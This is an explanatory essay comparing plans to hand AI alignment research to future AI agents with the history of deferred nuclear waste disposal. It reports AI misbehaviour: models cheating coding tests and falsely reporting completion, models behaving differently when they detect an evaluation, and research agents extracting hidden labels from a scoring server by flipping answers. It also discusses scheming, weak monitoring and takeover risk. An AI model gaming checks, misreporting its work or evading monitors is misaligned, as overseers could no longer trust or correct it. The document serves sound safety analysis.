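# Postponing AI Safety Problems to More Capable Systems, and the Record of Nuclear Waste Repositories

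## Safety problems left for later: alignment and spent nuclear fuel

In a deferral plan, the people responsible for an activity continue it and leave a known safety problem to be solved with a capability they expect to have later. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) keep building more capable systems without a reliable way to make them do what the developers intend, and a leading proposal is to have AI systems find one. In an older case, nuclear utilities began running reactors before anyone had a permanent place to put the used fuel, and most of the American fuel is still stored beside the reactors it came from.

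### Alignment and the limits of checking

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check its work. The problem is milder in ordinary software, because programmers write its rules line by line. Developers instead train a large AI model by running it on enormous numbers of examples and tasks, scoring its output, and adjusting its internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The resulting system scores well, but it may not pursue the goal behind the scoring, and developers cannot yet tell whether it does by examining those internal numbers.

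Impossible coding tasks show the gap on a small scale. Testers give a model a programming task that cannot be done and check whether it says so. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' figures for two models from the first half of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely stated that it had finished. The testers could catch this because they knew beforehand that any report of success had to be false. If they had not known the answer, the same report would have told them very little.

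Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have results that can be verified and that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though some are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to say exactly how. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy one on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a system nobody has built yet. Training on human approval teaches a model to produce work that reviewers approve of, which is close to producing correct work when reviewers judge well. On hard-to-supervise tasks, the work reviewers approve of may differ from correct work, and the training score does not measure the difference.

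Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to drop it. Bowkis and colleagues use the episode to show that science usually recovers from poor judgement because later experiments expose the mistake. Alignment researchers have no safe version of such an experiment, since nobody can responsibly put a very capable system in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does. They rely instead on indirect evidence from honesty tests, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes that read a model's internal signals. Judging how much this evidence reveals about how a very capable system would behave is itself a hard-to-supervise task.

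Some of these stand-ins are getting less reliable. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently. Standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately misaligned, including one named "Hacker-Opus". People also see very little of what AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) now do inside the companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts per thousand, staff read about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. Company leaders acknowledge the problem, and Pistillo and colleagues quote one statement that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring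 to a sufficient degree".

Research on capability, meaning what a system can do, is easier than alignment research because researchers can train a model, run it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study of AI agents that retrain other models to improve their alignment, raises the concern that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. Some alignment failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. If alignment does improve more slowly, the gap between what systems can do and what people can verify will grow during the wait, which is a problem for any plan to postpone alignment work.

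### What a deferral plan contains

Suppose a family moves into a new house before the town's sewer has reached the street. The household's waste goes into a holding tank in the garden, and the town expects to lay the sewer within a few years. The arrangement has the six parts that every deferral has:

- An activity that continues: the family lives in the house.
- An unsolved problem, known from the start: the waste has no permanent destination.
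- A later capability: the town will have a sewer.
- A check on what that capability delivers: an inspector tests the connection before anyone covers the pipe.
- A condition for continuing: the permit lets the family stay only while a contractor empties the tank on schedule.
- A party who answers for failure: if the sewer never comes, someone has to pay for emptying the tank indefinitely. Either the permit names that someone, or the family discovers in due course who it is.

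People who postpone a safety problem can easily announce the activity, the problem and a future solution while leaving out the other details, such as who will inspect the work and who will pay for it. The activity can go on just as well without those details, at least for some years.

Deferring a safety problem leaves someone obliged to solve it, whereas abandoning it means that nobody is looking for a solution or owes one. The two can look alike for a long time because the problem stays unsolved in both cases. An observer therefore has to look for other signs of deferral, such as money set aside, work under way, or a person or body that can be held to the promise.

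Another approach is to fix faults as they appear, which works when a failure is visible and leaves people able to repair it. Nuclear regulation partly follows this approach. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a paper on how narratives about the future shape AI policy, gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which updated its safety rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. The paper notes that writers on long-term AI risk, by contrast, often portray a catastrophic AI failure as final, with no second chance. It treats such worst cases as hypotheses to test rather than as a basis for policy. If every serious alignment failure were visible and survivable, developers could make repairs as they went and would have much less to postpone. Bowkis and colleagues think developers cannot count on this, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead them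 to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the error.

Deferrals also differ in who is supposed to do the later work. Engineers build the sewer, and the waste in the tank has no role in that work. The waste also grows no more dangerous as the engineers get better at their jobs. Many postponed problems are similar, in that later people use better tools to deal with a hazard that has stayed roughly the same.

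Like spent nuclear fuel, alignment can be left to later people, but the plans that matter most here rely on automated alignment research, in which AI agents propose, run and interpret the work. The systems meant to solve the problem would then belong to the same line as the systems that pose the hazard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race towards AI that far surpasses people, argues that early human-level systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that building more capable ones would improve the chances but increase the risk of catastrophic misalignment. Supporters of automation propose moving in small steps, so that each generation of agents only has to help align a slightly more capable successor. This approach still needs a first generation that people can trust and a reliable check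 at every later step.

The two forms of deferral differ most in how the work can be checked. A town inspector can test a sewer without relying on the sewer for evidence, but an AI system may recognise that it is being inspected, and if it also does the research, it will have produced much of the evidence the inspector reads. There is a wide middle ground in which people use AI as a tool and judge the work themselves. They leave it once they can no longer tell whether the work is right, and they may not notice when that happens.

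### Spent fuel, interim storage and repositories

The *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (1997), an international treaty, defines spent fuel as fuel that has been irradiated in a reactor core and permanently removed from it. After several years in a reactor, the fuel can no longer sustain a chain reaction economically, and by then it is hot and intensely radioactive. It consists mostly of the original uranium, along with plutonium and other radioactive material produced in the reactor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, spent fuel needs to be isolated from the environment for up to 1 million years, about two hundred times as long as people have kept written records.

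Operators first put the fuel in pools beside the reactor, where water cools it and shields workers from the radiation. After several years they can move it to dry casks, which need no pumps and stand on a concrete pad or in a bunker inside a guarded perimeter. Both are forms of interim storage, which keeps spent fuel at the surface until it goes to a repository, a deep underground facility for permanent disposal. The treaty defines storage as holding the fuel with the intention of retrieving it, and disposal as putting it in a suitable facility without that intention.

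A storage cask needs guards, inspections and an owner with money for as long as it is in use, whereas a repository's containers and rock are meant to contain the fuel after the staff have left. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) describes the Finnish design, which seals the fuel in iron-and-copper canisters and places them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock. States that join the treaty also undertake to aim to avoid "imposing undue burdens on future generations". Storage without an end date is hard to reconcile with that aim, since it leaves people who never used the electricity to guard the fuel and pay for its storage.

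Storing nuclear waste is very different from abandoning it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites in the United States* (2026) counts 26 "stranded" sites, which hold nuclear waste but no longer have a working reactor, and stresses that the waste there remains under regulatory oversight. The deferred problem of disposal remains at these sites even though the reactors have stopped running.

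Two repository projects come up repeatedly below. Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, is still the only site that US law permits as a candidate for the country's permanent repository, but Congress has appropriated no new money for it since the 2010 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Onkalo, on Finland's west coast, has received the world's first operating licence for a spent fuel repository. *Historiallinen päätös* (2026), an announcement by its operator, Posiva, dates the licence to 22 October 2026. Onkalo cannot accept fuel until the regulator completes a final inspection, and World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports no start date.

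### Why compare the two

Writers on AI policy already often draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies that look to the early atomic age, often to the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Those studies mostly concern how states might govern a powerful new technology. The history of nuclear waste bears on the narrower question of what happens when an industry starts work expecting someone to solve a known problem later.

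According to the Congressional Research Service, when the United States built its existing reactors, people expected that someone would take the spent fuel away, either for permanent disposal or for reprocessing, which separates out the plutonium and uranium to make new fuel. Reprocessing never became a commercial business there, for economic reasons and because separated plutonium can be used in weapons. Central storage and disposal sites proved hard to establish. By May 2026, about 99,000 metric tons of commercial spent fuel had accumulated, and the total grows by about 2,200 tons a year. Finland began from a similar position and, after more than 40 years of preparation, has a licensed facility. Researchers can ask why the American expectation failed while Finland's is close to being met, but they cannot yet make a similar comparison for alignment.

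| Part of the deferral | Nuclear power | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity that continues | Running reactors | Building and using more capable systems |
| Unsolved problem | Isolating spent fuel for up to a million years | Alignment where people cannot check the work |
| Later capability | A repository, or reprocessing | AI agents that can do alignment research |
| Check | A regulator's licensing review | People's assessment of evidence that AI agents increasingly produce |
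| Condition for continuing | Storage that meets the regulator's rules | Mostly limits that developers set for themselves |
| Party who answers | The licence holder, then the state | The developer as far as it is able, then whoever the failure reaches |

The nuclear entry in the last row comes from the *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management*, but American practice has been messier. According to a congressional hearing memo reproduced in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), electricity customers paid a fee towards disposal, and taxpayers have since paid reactor owners $12.2 billion because the government did not collect the fuel on time. Money can make up for much of that delay because the fuel stays in its casks in the meantime, but it is hard to see what payment would make up for losing control of an AI system.

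The comparison has limits. Repositories are left to later people with better tools, so the nuclear record is little help in judging whether an AI system can be trusted to do research on its own successors. It is more relevant to the promise of a later solution, the conditions attached to that promise and its cost. Delay also has different consequences. Fuel in a cask slowly loses heat and radioactivity, and a ten-year delay is expensive but tolerable. AI companies, according to Pistillo and colleagues, expect agents to be running all of AI research and development by 2027 or 2028, and the field has no equivalent of a cask to contain the problem in the meantime. On the other hand, much of the trouble at Yucca Mountain has been political and legal opposition to putting the waste in a particular place. Alignment research needs no host county, so its promise could fare better than the American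 repository promise did, or fail for reasons the nuclear industry never faced.

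## How AI systems are meant to take over alignment research

People who expect alignment to be solved later rely mostly on a plan to build AI researchers in generations, each of which helps people make the next one safe. Bowkis and colleagues, who doubt that the plan will work, outline it by combining several researchers' proposals. In their outline, Agent 0 is the first agent that can do useful research, Agent 1 is its more capable successor, and the numbering continues up to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

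1. Developers build Agent 0, which can write code, run experiments and design evaluations. They confirm that it is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on ways to align Agent 1.
3. From all the evidence, they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
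4. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, and copies of it join the work on Agent 2.
5. The cycle repeats, and people delegate more of the research each time.
6. Once agents outperform people at every relevant alignment task, people give them primary responsibility for the research. This is the handover.

The plan relies on keeping each step small enough that an agent can do the research needed to align its successor.

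To qualify, an agent must not be scheming, which is a less demanding requirement than being aligned. An agent that sometimes cheats on a coding test can still pass, because isolated misbehaviour does not count as scheming under the definition. The requirement for the assessment is stricter. It must show a low risk of scheming and be calibrated, so that of the agents assessed as having a 1% risk, about one in a hundred turns out to be scheming. Bowkis and colleagues add in a footnote that if Agent 1 will do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent 2.

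Early on, agents might improve scores on alignment metrics, build test environments and monitor other models, while people choose the targets and draw the conclusions. Later, agents would invent the metrics, propose research directions and write more and more of the assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare the people at that stage to a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants.

The plan can fail in an obvious way if Agent 0 is scheming after all and sabotages the research. It can also fail if people and agents find no way to align the next agent, but then they know they have failed and can hold the new agent back if the company is willing. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about assessments that are convincing but wrong.

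### Leike's proposal and Superalignment

In 2022, Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed that researchers build what start-ups call a "minimum viable product" for alignment, an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. People might be unable to find a complete solution by themselves, but a machine could try many ideas in parallel and leave people to pick out the good ones. The main premise, which Leike repeated in a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. Leike also acknowledged that a system good at alignment research is probably close to one that speeds up AI research in general, so it might advance capabilities more than alignment.

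OpenAI built a team around the idea in July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Leike and the company's cofounder Ilya Sutskever, set the goal of a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work and align superintelligence step by step. Aligning the first such researcher would itself take three pieces of work:

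- **Training.** People cannot score work they cannot evaluate, so AI systems would help them evaluate it, an approach called scalable oversight. The team would also study how models carry over what they learn on tasks people can supervise to tasks people cannot.
- **Validation.** Automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model.
- **Stress tests.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its methods caught the worst of them.

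This plan was unusually specific for a deferral plan. OpenAI named the later capability, set a four-year deadline (July 2027), and promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. To count as a success, a solution had to come with evidence that convinced machine learning and safety researchers. OpenAI did not say it would stop if the work failed, but hoped its findings would then let it and others "plan appropriately". The team lasted ten months, and half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that it never got the promised computing power.

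The introduction to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, adds the word "trustworthy" to the description of the human-level researcher that would then solve the rest of the problem. Later versions of the plan differ mostly over how people could establish that trust.

### Clymer's conditions

In 2025 the safety researcher Josh Clymer argued that a developer should pass the remaining safety work to AI agents when this is safer than keeping people in charge of oversight. Two conditions would together be enough. The agents must match human experts in the skills that matter for safety, which developers can test much as they test job candidates. They must also be trustworthy, meaning that they behave as safely on the real task as they did in testing.

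Clymer expects trust to be the harder condition to verify and offers four arguments that a developer could combine:

- The agents are aligned, and will stay so until they finish the task.
- Automated safeguards would hold even if the agents were misaligned.
- People have already supervised so much AI research on the question that more of it would change little.
- The agents have incentives to behave, much as employees do.

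The comparison with human oversight is reasonable but incomplete. Someone who has to approve the results of 10,000 research tasks a day is not really overseeing them, so removing that person may reduce safety very little. But the comparison omits the option of pausing until people can check the work. Both of Clymer's conditions could hold even if handing the work to AI systems and keeping it with people were both very dangerous, and Clymer deliberately does not address the absolute level of risk.

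Clymer, posting as joshc (2025), later sketched a possible version of the chain in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. Developers begin with agents that reliably follow instructions on machine-learning projects that would take a human expert 12 months. They ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month projects. That system builds one that people can also trust in other fields, such as leadership and diplomacy, and after many rounds the agents are far more capable, and reliable in more fields. Clymer points out that this works only if building a system that can be trusted with 24-month projects is itself a 12-month project.

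It is not obvious how a weaker agent could judge a stronger one. Clymer suggests having many 12-month agents score a single 24-month agent together. Alternatively, the weaker agents could set problems to which they already have the answers, such as forecasting questions taken from historical data. That is a sensible way to train forecasters, but nobody already has the answer to whether a new kind of AI system is safe.

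### Carlsmith's order of automation

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses more on which kinds of research people can evaluate. Evaluating "number-go-up" research, which is common in capability work, mainly means checking whether a measured score improved. "Normal science" takes more judgement, but experiments can contradict a hypothesis and mathematicians can check a proof. People evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts about the distant future, mostly by thinking about it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

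Much alignment research is normal science, so Carlsmith would automate that part first. Developers could then use large numbers of automated researchers to improve methods of evaluation, such as ways to detect scheming or predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar tasks. With better methods, people could then automate the conceptual part. The experiments so far belong to the first stage. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* covers only problems that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research.

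People can evaluate a piece of research directly, or they can evaluate the process that produced it, for example by studying how an agent behaves on tasks they can check. AI assistance helps with direct evaluation, but nobody knows how much. Carlsmith doubts that such assistance would enable average online crowdworkers to judge new work in string theory, and people judging the research of much more capable agents may be in a similar position.

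Carlsmith's milestone is AI that safely performs all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Following Leike, Carlsmith calls this an "alignment MVP", after "minimum viable product". Reaching it does not have to mean a handover, because people could keep supervising the research and watch for problems as it ran. Getting there requires solving evaluation, dealing with scheming, and finding enough time, data, computing power and staff. Carlsmith has no clever way to secure these resources and says that restraint in building more capable systems remains extremely important.

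### Deferring to AI in a hurry

The version that gives AI the most to do comes from Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), in which Ryan Greenblatt, with Julian Stastny, considers letting agents do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors. The agents would also make the strategic decisions and manage outside dangers, such as other developers' misaligned systems or terrorist misuse. People would keep control of long-run questions of value, such as how the world should be governed. Greenblatt thinks rushing this "poses huge risks" and would much prefer more time, but considers it probably the best strategy available if there is no more time.

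Greenblatt would hand the work over to agents only slightly above the minimum capability needed, because less capable agents are less likely to scheme, easier to oversee and worse at seizing power. They would still have to do good work on tasks where nobody can check the result, including making the next deferral go well.

Much depends on two assumptions. Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, although avoiding it is a large part of the difficulty. Greenblatt also assumes that they have dealt with anything else that could make tests misleading, including models' increasing tendency, described by Pistillo and colleagues, to recognise tests and behave differently in them.

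| Version | What it leaves to AI | What people must solve first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leike, 2022 | Most of the research towards a full solution | Aligning one system well enough to speed up alignment research |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Most of the work of aligning superintelligence | Aligning, validating and stress-testing a roughly human-level researcher |
| Clymer, 2025 | The remaining safety work, or the building of a safe successor | Agents that match experts and behave as safely in use as in tests |
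| Carlsmith, 2025 | Empirical alignment research, then conceptual research | Evaluating the work, handling scheming, and securing time and resources |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Successors, outside dangers and strategy | Preventing scheming, and getting sincere, competent work on tasks nobody can check |

In each of these versions, people have to solve some part of alignment before they can leave the rest to AI.

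### The odds over many steps

A chain of steps is less reliable than any single step in it. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is *pⁿ*. With ten steps and *p* = 0.95, that chance is about 0.60. Raising it to 0.90 requires a *p* of about 0.99, which means each step can fail only about one time in a hundred instead of one in twenty.

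Taking smaller steps does not automatically help, because more of them are needed. Ten independent steps that each have a 95% chance of success will all succeed about 60% of the time, but twenty such steps will all succeed only 36% of the time. To get back to 60%, each of the twenty must have about a 97.5% chance of success, so halving the size of the steps helps only if it more than halves the risk of each.

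These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured *p* for any step. The steps are also unlikely to be independent. If developers align every generation with the same sound method, success at the first step makes success at later steps more likely, and the whole chain is more likely to succeed than the calculation implies. But if the method has a hidden flaw, every generation may inherit it, including the agents that check for flaws.

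Clymer replies that errors need not accumulate, because later agents can repair them. Clymer compares alignment to a ball resting in a bowl. A small change between generations nudges the ball, and it rolls back as the agents find and fix what the change broke. Only a large change knocks it out. Partly aligned agents would build better aligned ones, in what Clymer calls a "basin of instruction following". Greenblatt describes a similar "Basin of Good Deference" and is fairly confident that something like it exists, though reaching it may be very hard.

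Repairing flaws would greatly improve the odds of success. Suppose each of the ten steps has a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw, and later agents repair four out of five such flaws before they do lasting harm. The effective failure rate drops to 1% per step, and the chance of getting through all ten rises from 0.60 to about 0.90.

The reply assumes that a flawed agent still wants to find its own flaws, can recognise them, and has time to fix them before they cause a disaster. A careless agent might meet these conditions, but a scheming agent would have a reason to hide its flaws and pass them on, so its repair rate could be close to zero.

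Repair therefore mainly helps the later steps and does not protect the first. If the first agent is sound with probability 0.70, and each of the nine later steps succeeds with probability 0.99, the chain succeeds about 64% of the time, and most of the risk comes from the first agent. Clymer more or less accepts this and regards stopping the early agents from scheming as the main job left for people, but concedes that those agents might scheme by default.

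### Whether the helper must already be aligned

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* prompted Clymer's post, object to that first step. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would be capable enough to be dangerous, so people could rely on its solution only if they could already trust it. Making such an AI trustworthy is the problem they wanted it to solve. Both men reviewed *The Problem* (2025), in which their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls plans to use unaligned AI to align superintelligence "unsound".

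MIRI compares testing an AI to deciding whether to give someone great power. Watching how candidates use power in a board game reveals nothing if they know you are watching, because anyone planning to abuse real power would play nicely. Similarly, an AI that cannot take over during a test may act differently once it can, and developers may then get no second chance.

Vaniver, a commenter on Clymer's post, recalls an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was trained to hold a ball using people's ratings. The hand learned to look as if it were holding the ball, because that was easier and the raters could not tell the difference. Vaniver expects the same to happen with arguments about whether an alignment plan will work, and complains that Clymer's first step "assumes you already have a solution to alignment".

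Supporters of the plan answer that a roughly human-level AI researcher is easier to align than a superintelligence. Carlsmith argues that anyone who could align a superintelligence directly could also align such a researcher, so the indirect approach is available whenever the direct one is, and may be available even when the direct one is not. This is a good reason to prefer the indirect approach, but it does not show that either will work, and Carlsmith allows that both might fail.

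The answer also depends on what "human-level" means. MIRI does not expect AI to stay near the human level for long, and points to AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it far better than any person in three days. MIRI also expects AI to be worse than people at some skills and far better at others. Greenblatt partly agrees, noting that agents no more capable than top experts might still run more than 30 times as fast. If alignment research needs an expert's general ability to learn, agents with that ability would probably be far beyond people in many fields, because they can train on so much more data. Developers who want human-level AI to do alignment research would therefore have to stop at that level on purpose, at least long enough to get the work done.

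The objection is also too strong, because people can get some useful alignment research from an AI they do not trust. A formal proof that passes a reliable checker is correct even if a scheming AI wrote it, and other people can rerun an experiment. Carlsmith considers getting research from scheming AIs in this way and calls it "quite scary". People would have to evaluate the results very well, and a schemer could still hold back its best ideas or try to escape.

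Clymer also distinguishes between being able to seize power and being given it. An early agent in the chain might be able to take over, but it would be assigned a research project much like those it trained on, so to take over it would have to disobey instructions in a familiar setting. This partly answers the worry that good behaviour will break down in unfamiliar situations, but it does not address MIRI's board-game example, in which the candidate planned to betray from the start.

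Vaniver's complaint is fair for the more ambitious of the two routes Clymer describes, which begins with agents that people could trust with unlimited power. The more modest route begins with agents that reliably follow instructions on year-long research projects. This is well short of full alignment, so the plan is less circular than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. But year-long projects include many judgements that nobody can check, so before people can hand over the rest of alignment, they have to build agents that make those judgements honestly and carefully for reasons other than the fear of being caught.

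### Opinions in 2026

Whether developers can build that first agent depends partly on current models, and several researchers have become more hopeful on this point. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He had been unsure whether it would hold up as developers expanded reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success on tasks. Some early models trained heavily in this way behaved worryingly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on test cases, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes Leike's caution that a solvable problem still needs people to "keep doing the work".

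In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, similarly describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but still considers alignment unsolved. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak had already rejected the idea that an "AI scientist" would solve the problem.

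Good behaviour in today's models is some evidence that a usable Agent 0 is possible, but much weaker evidence about the later agents, which will be more capable and nobody has been able to test.

Greenblatt tentatively gives the agents a better than 90% chance of managing the risks after a good start, even with only a small or moderate lead over outside dangers, such as a month. This estimate does not include the chance of getting a good start. If that chance were 50%, the overall chance of success would be roughly 45%. Greenblatt also expects each generation of agents to need work to keep it trustworthy, beyond the work that makes it more capable. This additional work, which Greenblatt calls a tax, could be negligible or could take ten times the effort spent on capability. At the high end, a month's lead would allow little progress unless the agents found ways to gain more time. According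 to Transformer, Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, does not expect anyone to solve alignment in time. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised in August 2026, he said the problem was probably solvable, "but not in three months". Plan A, which he recommends, allows a pause in AI development to continue until alignment is solved.

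## What AI alignment researchers have achieved so far

Every version of the plan needs a first agent that can do useful alignment research. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents did such research on problems where a program could score the result. In both studies, the agents outscored people within days and at low cost. They also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem.

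### Supervising a stronger model with a weaker one

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Jan Leike, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, an open problem in alignment. People may one day have to train systems that know more than they do, and some of their feedback will be wrong. Researchers imitate this situation by training a strong language model on labels from a weak one, which stands in for the human supervisor and makes a fair number of mistakes. If the strong model simply copies the labels, it learns the mistakes too. But it already has much relevant knowledge from its earlier training, and a good method would draw on that knowledge where the labels are wrong.

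Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. It compares the student's accuracy with the teacher's and with a ceiling, which is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered 10 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does only as well as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the wrong labels did no harm. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than the teacher.

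Wen and colleagues used two small open Qwen models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, so that each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23.

They then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same problem, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code, and send predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the sandboxes. They gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data, and let it decide the rest. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best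 method had a PGR of 0.97. In the example above, that would put the student at more than 79%, compared with about 65% for the human-tuned method. The experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Without the vague starting directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. Detailed instructions hurt performance. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed into full training runs instead of first trying experiments that needed little compute, as they did when left alone.

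The agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. Most of the methods were simple and intuitive, though they call some "alien". One of these, with a PGR of 0.75, looks at how the strong model groups the examples internally and keeps the half whose labels best fit that grouping. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. This gives some support to Leike's premise that evaluating research is easier than producing it, at least for ideas of this size.

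### Where the methods stopped working

The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they chose among methods using the same data that produced the final score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing such methods on entirely separate datasets.

They tried two of the methods on tasks of judging whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct. They allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer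 for code than for mathematics.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how often the teacher errs on each kind of example and corrects the labels accordingly. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but its PGR in the technical account is 0.78, well short of the best. Wen and colleagues suspect they got too little out of the model because they asked it only for a one-token choice between two replies, without letting it reason first. That may be right, and one trial of one method cannot rule it out. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data at hand, which would explain the result just as well.

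Some agents skipped the research problem. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it didn't need the teacher. On the coding task, some agents ran the code against their own tests and used the results. Others grouped the programs by which AI model had written them and worked out which models made more mistakes. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server. They submitted the same predictions twice with one answer flipped, and the higher score showed which answer was correct. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

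The researchers had predicted none of this. When they patched one loophole, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that exploited loopholes, so these do not account for the 0.97. More worryingly, the shortcuts on mathematics and code also worked on test problems that the researchers had deliberately made different from the training problems. Such tests are the standard way to expose a method that has only learned the quirks of its training set, but here they would have missed the shortcuts.

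### Ten known alignment failures

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner had agents work on actual misbehaviour. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, retrained small open models to reduce ten failures, one at a time:

- deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty;
- sycophancy, or giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees;
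- jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets the model to do something harmful;
- prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing;
- power seeking and reward hacking, which means exploiting the measure of a goal instead of pursuing the goal;
- social bias and privacy violations.

For each failure the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured progress on each benchmark much as PGR does, with a perfect score as the ceiling:

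closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any term is zero. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but makes no progress on a third benchmark therefore scores zero.

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared a leaderboard. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. Before training, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method, and it could not revise the paper after seeing the result. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

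According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. In further tests by Chen and colleagues, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The methods reduced misbehaviour in nearly all the audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks another through them to provoke bad behaviour.

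Chen and colleagues chose held-out benchmarks that were new to the agents but tested the same mechanism in a different setting. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure. A model can also lie because someone instructs it to, and a fix for lying under pressure may not help with that.

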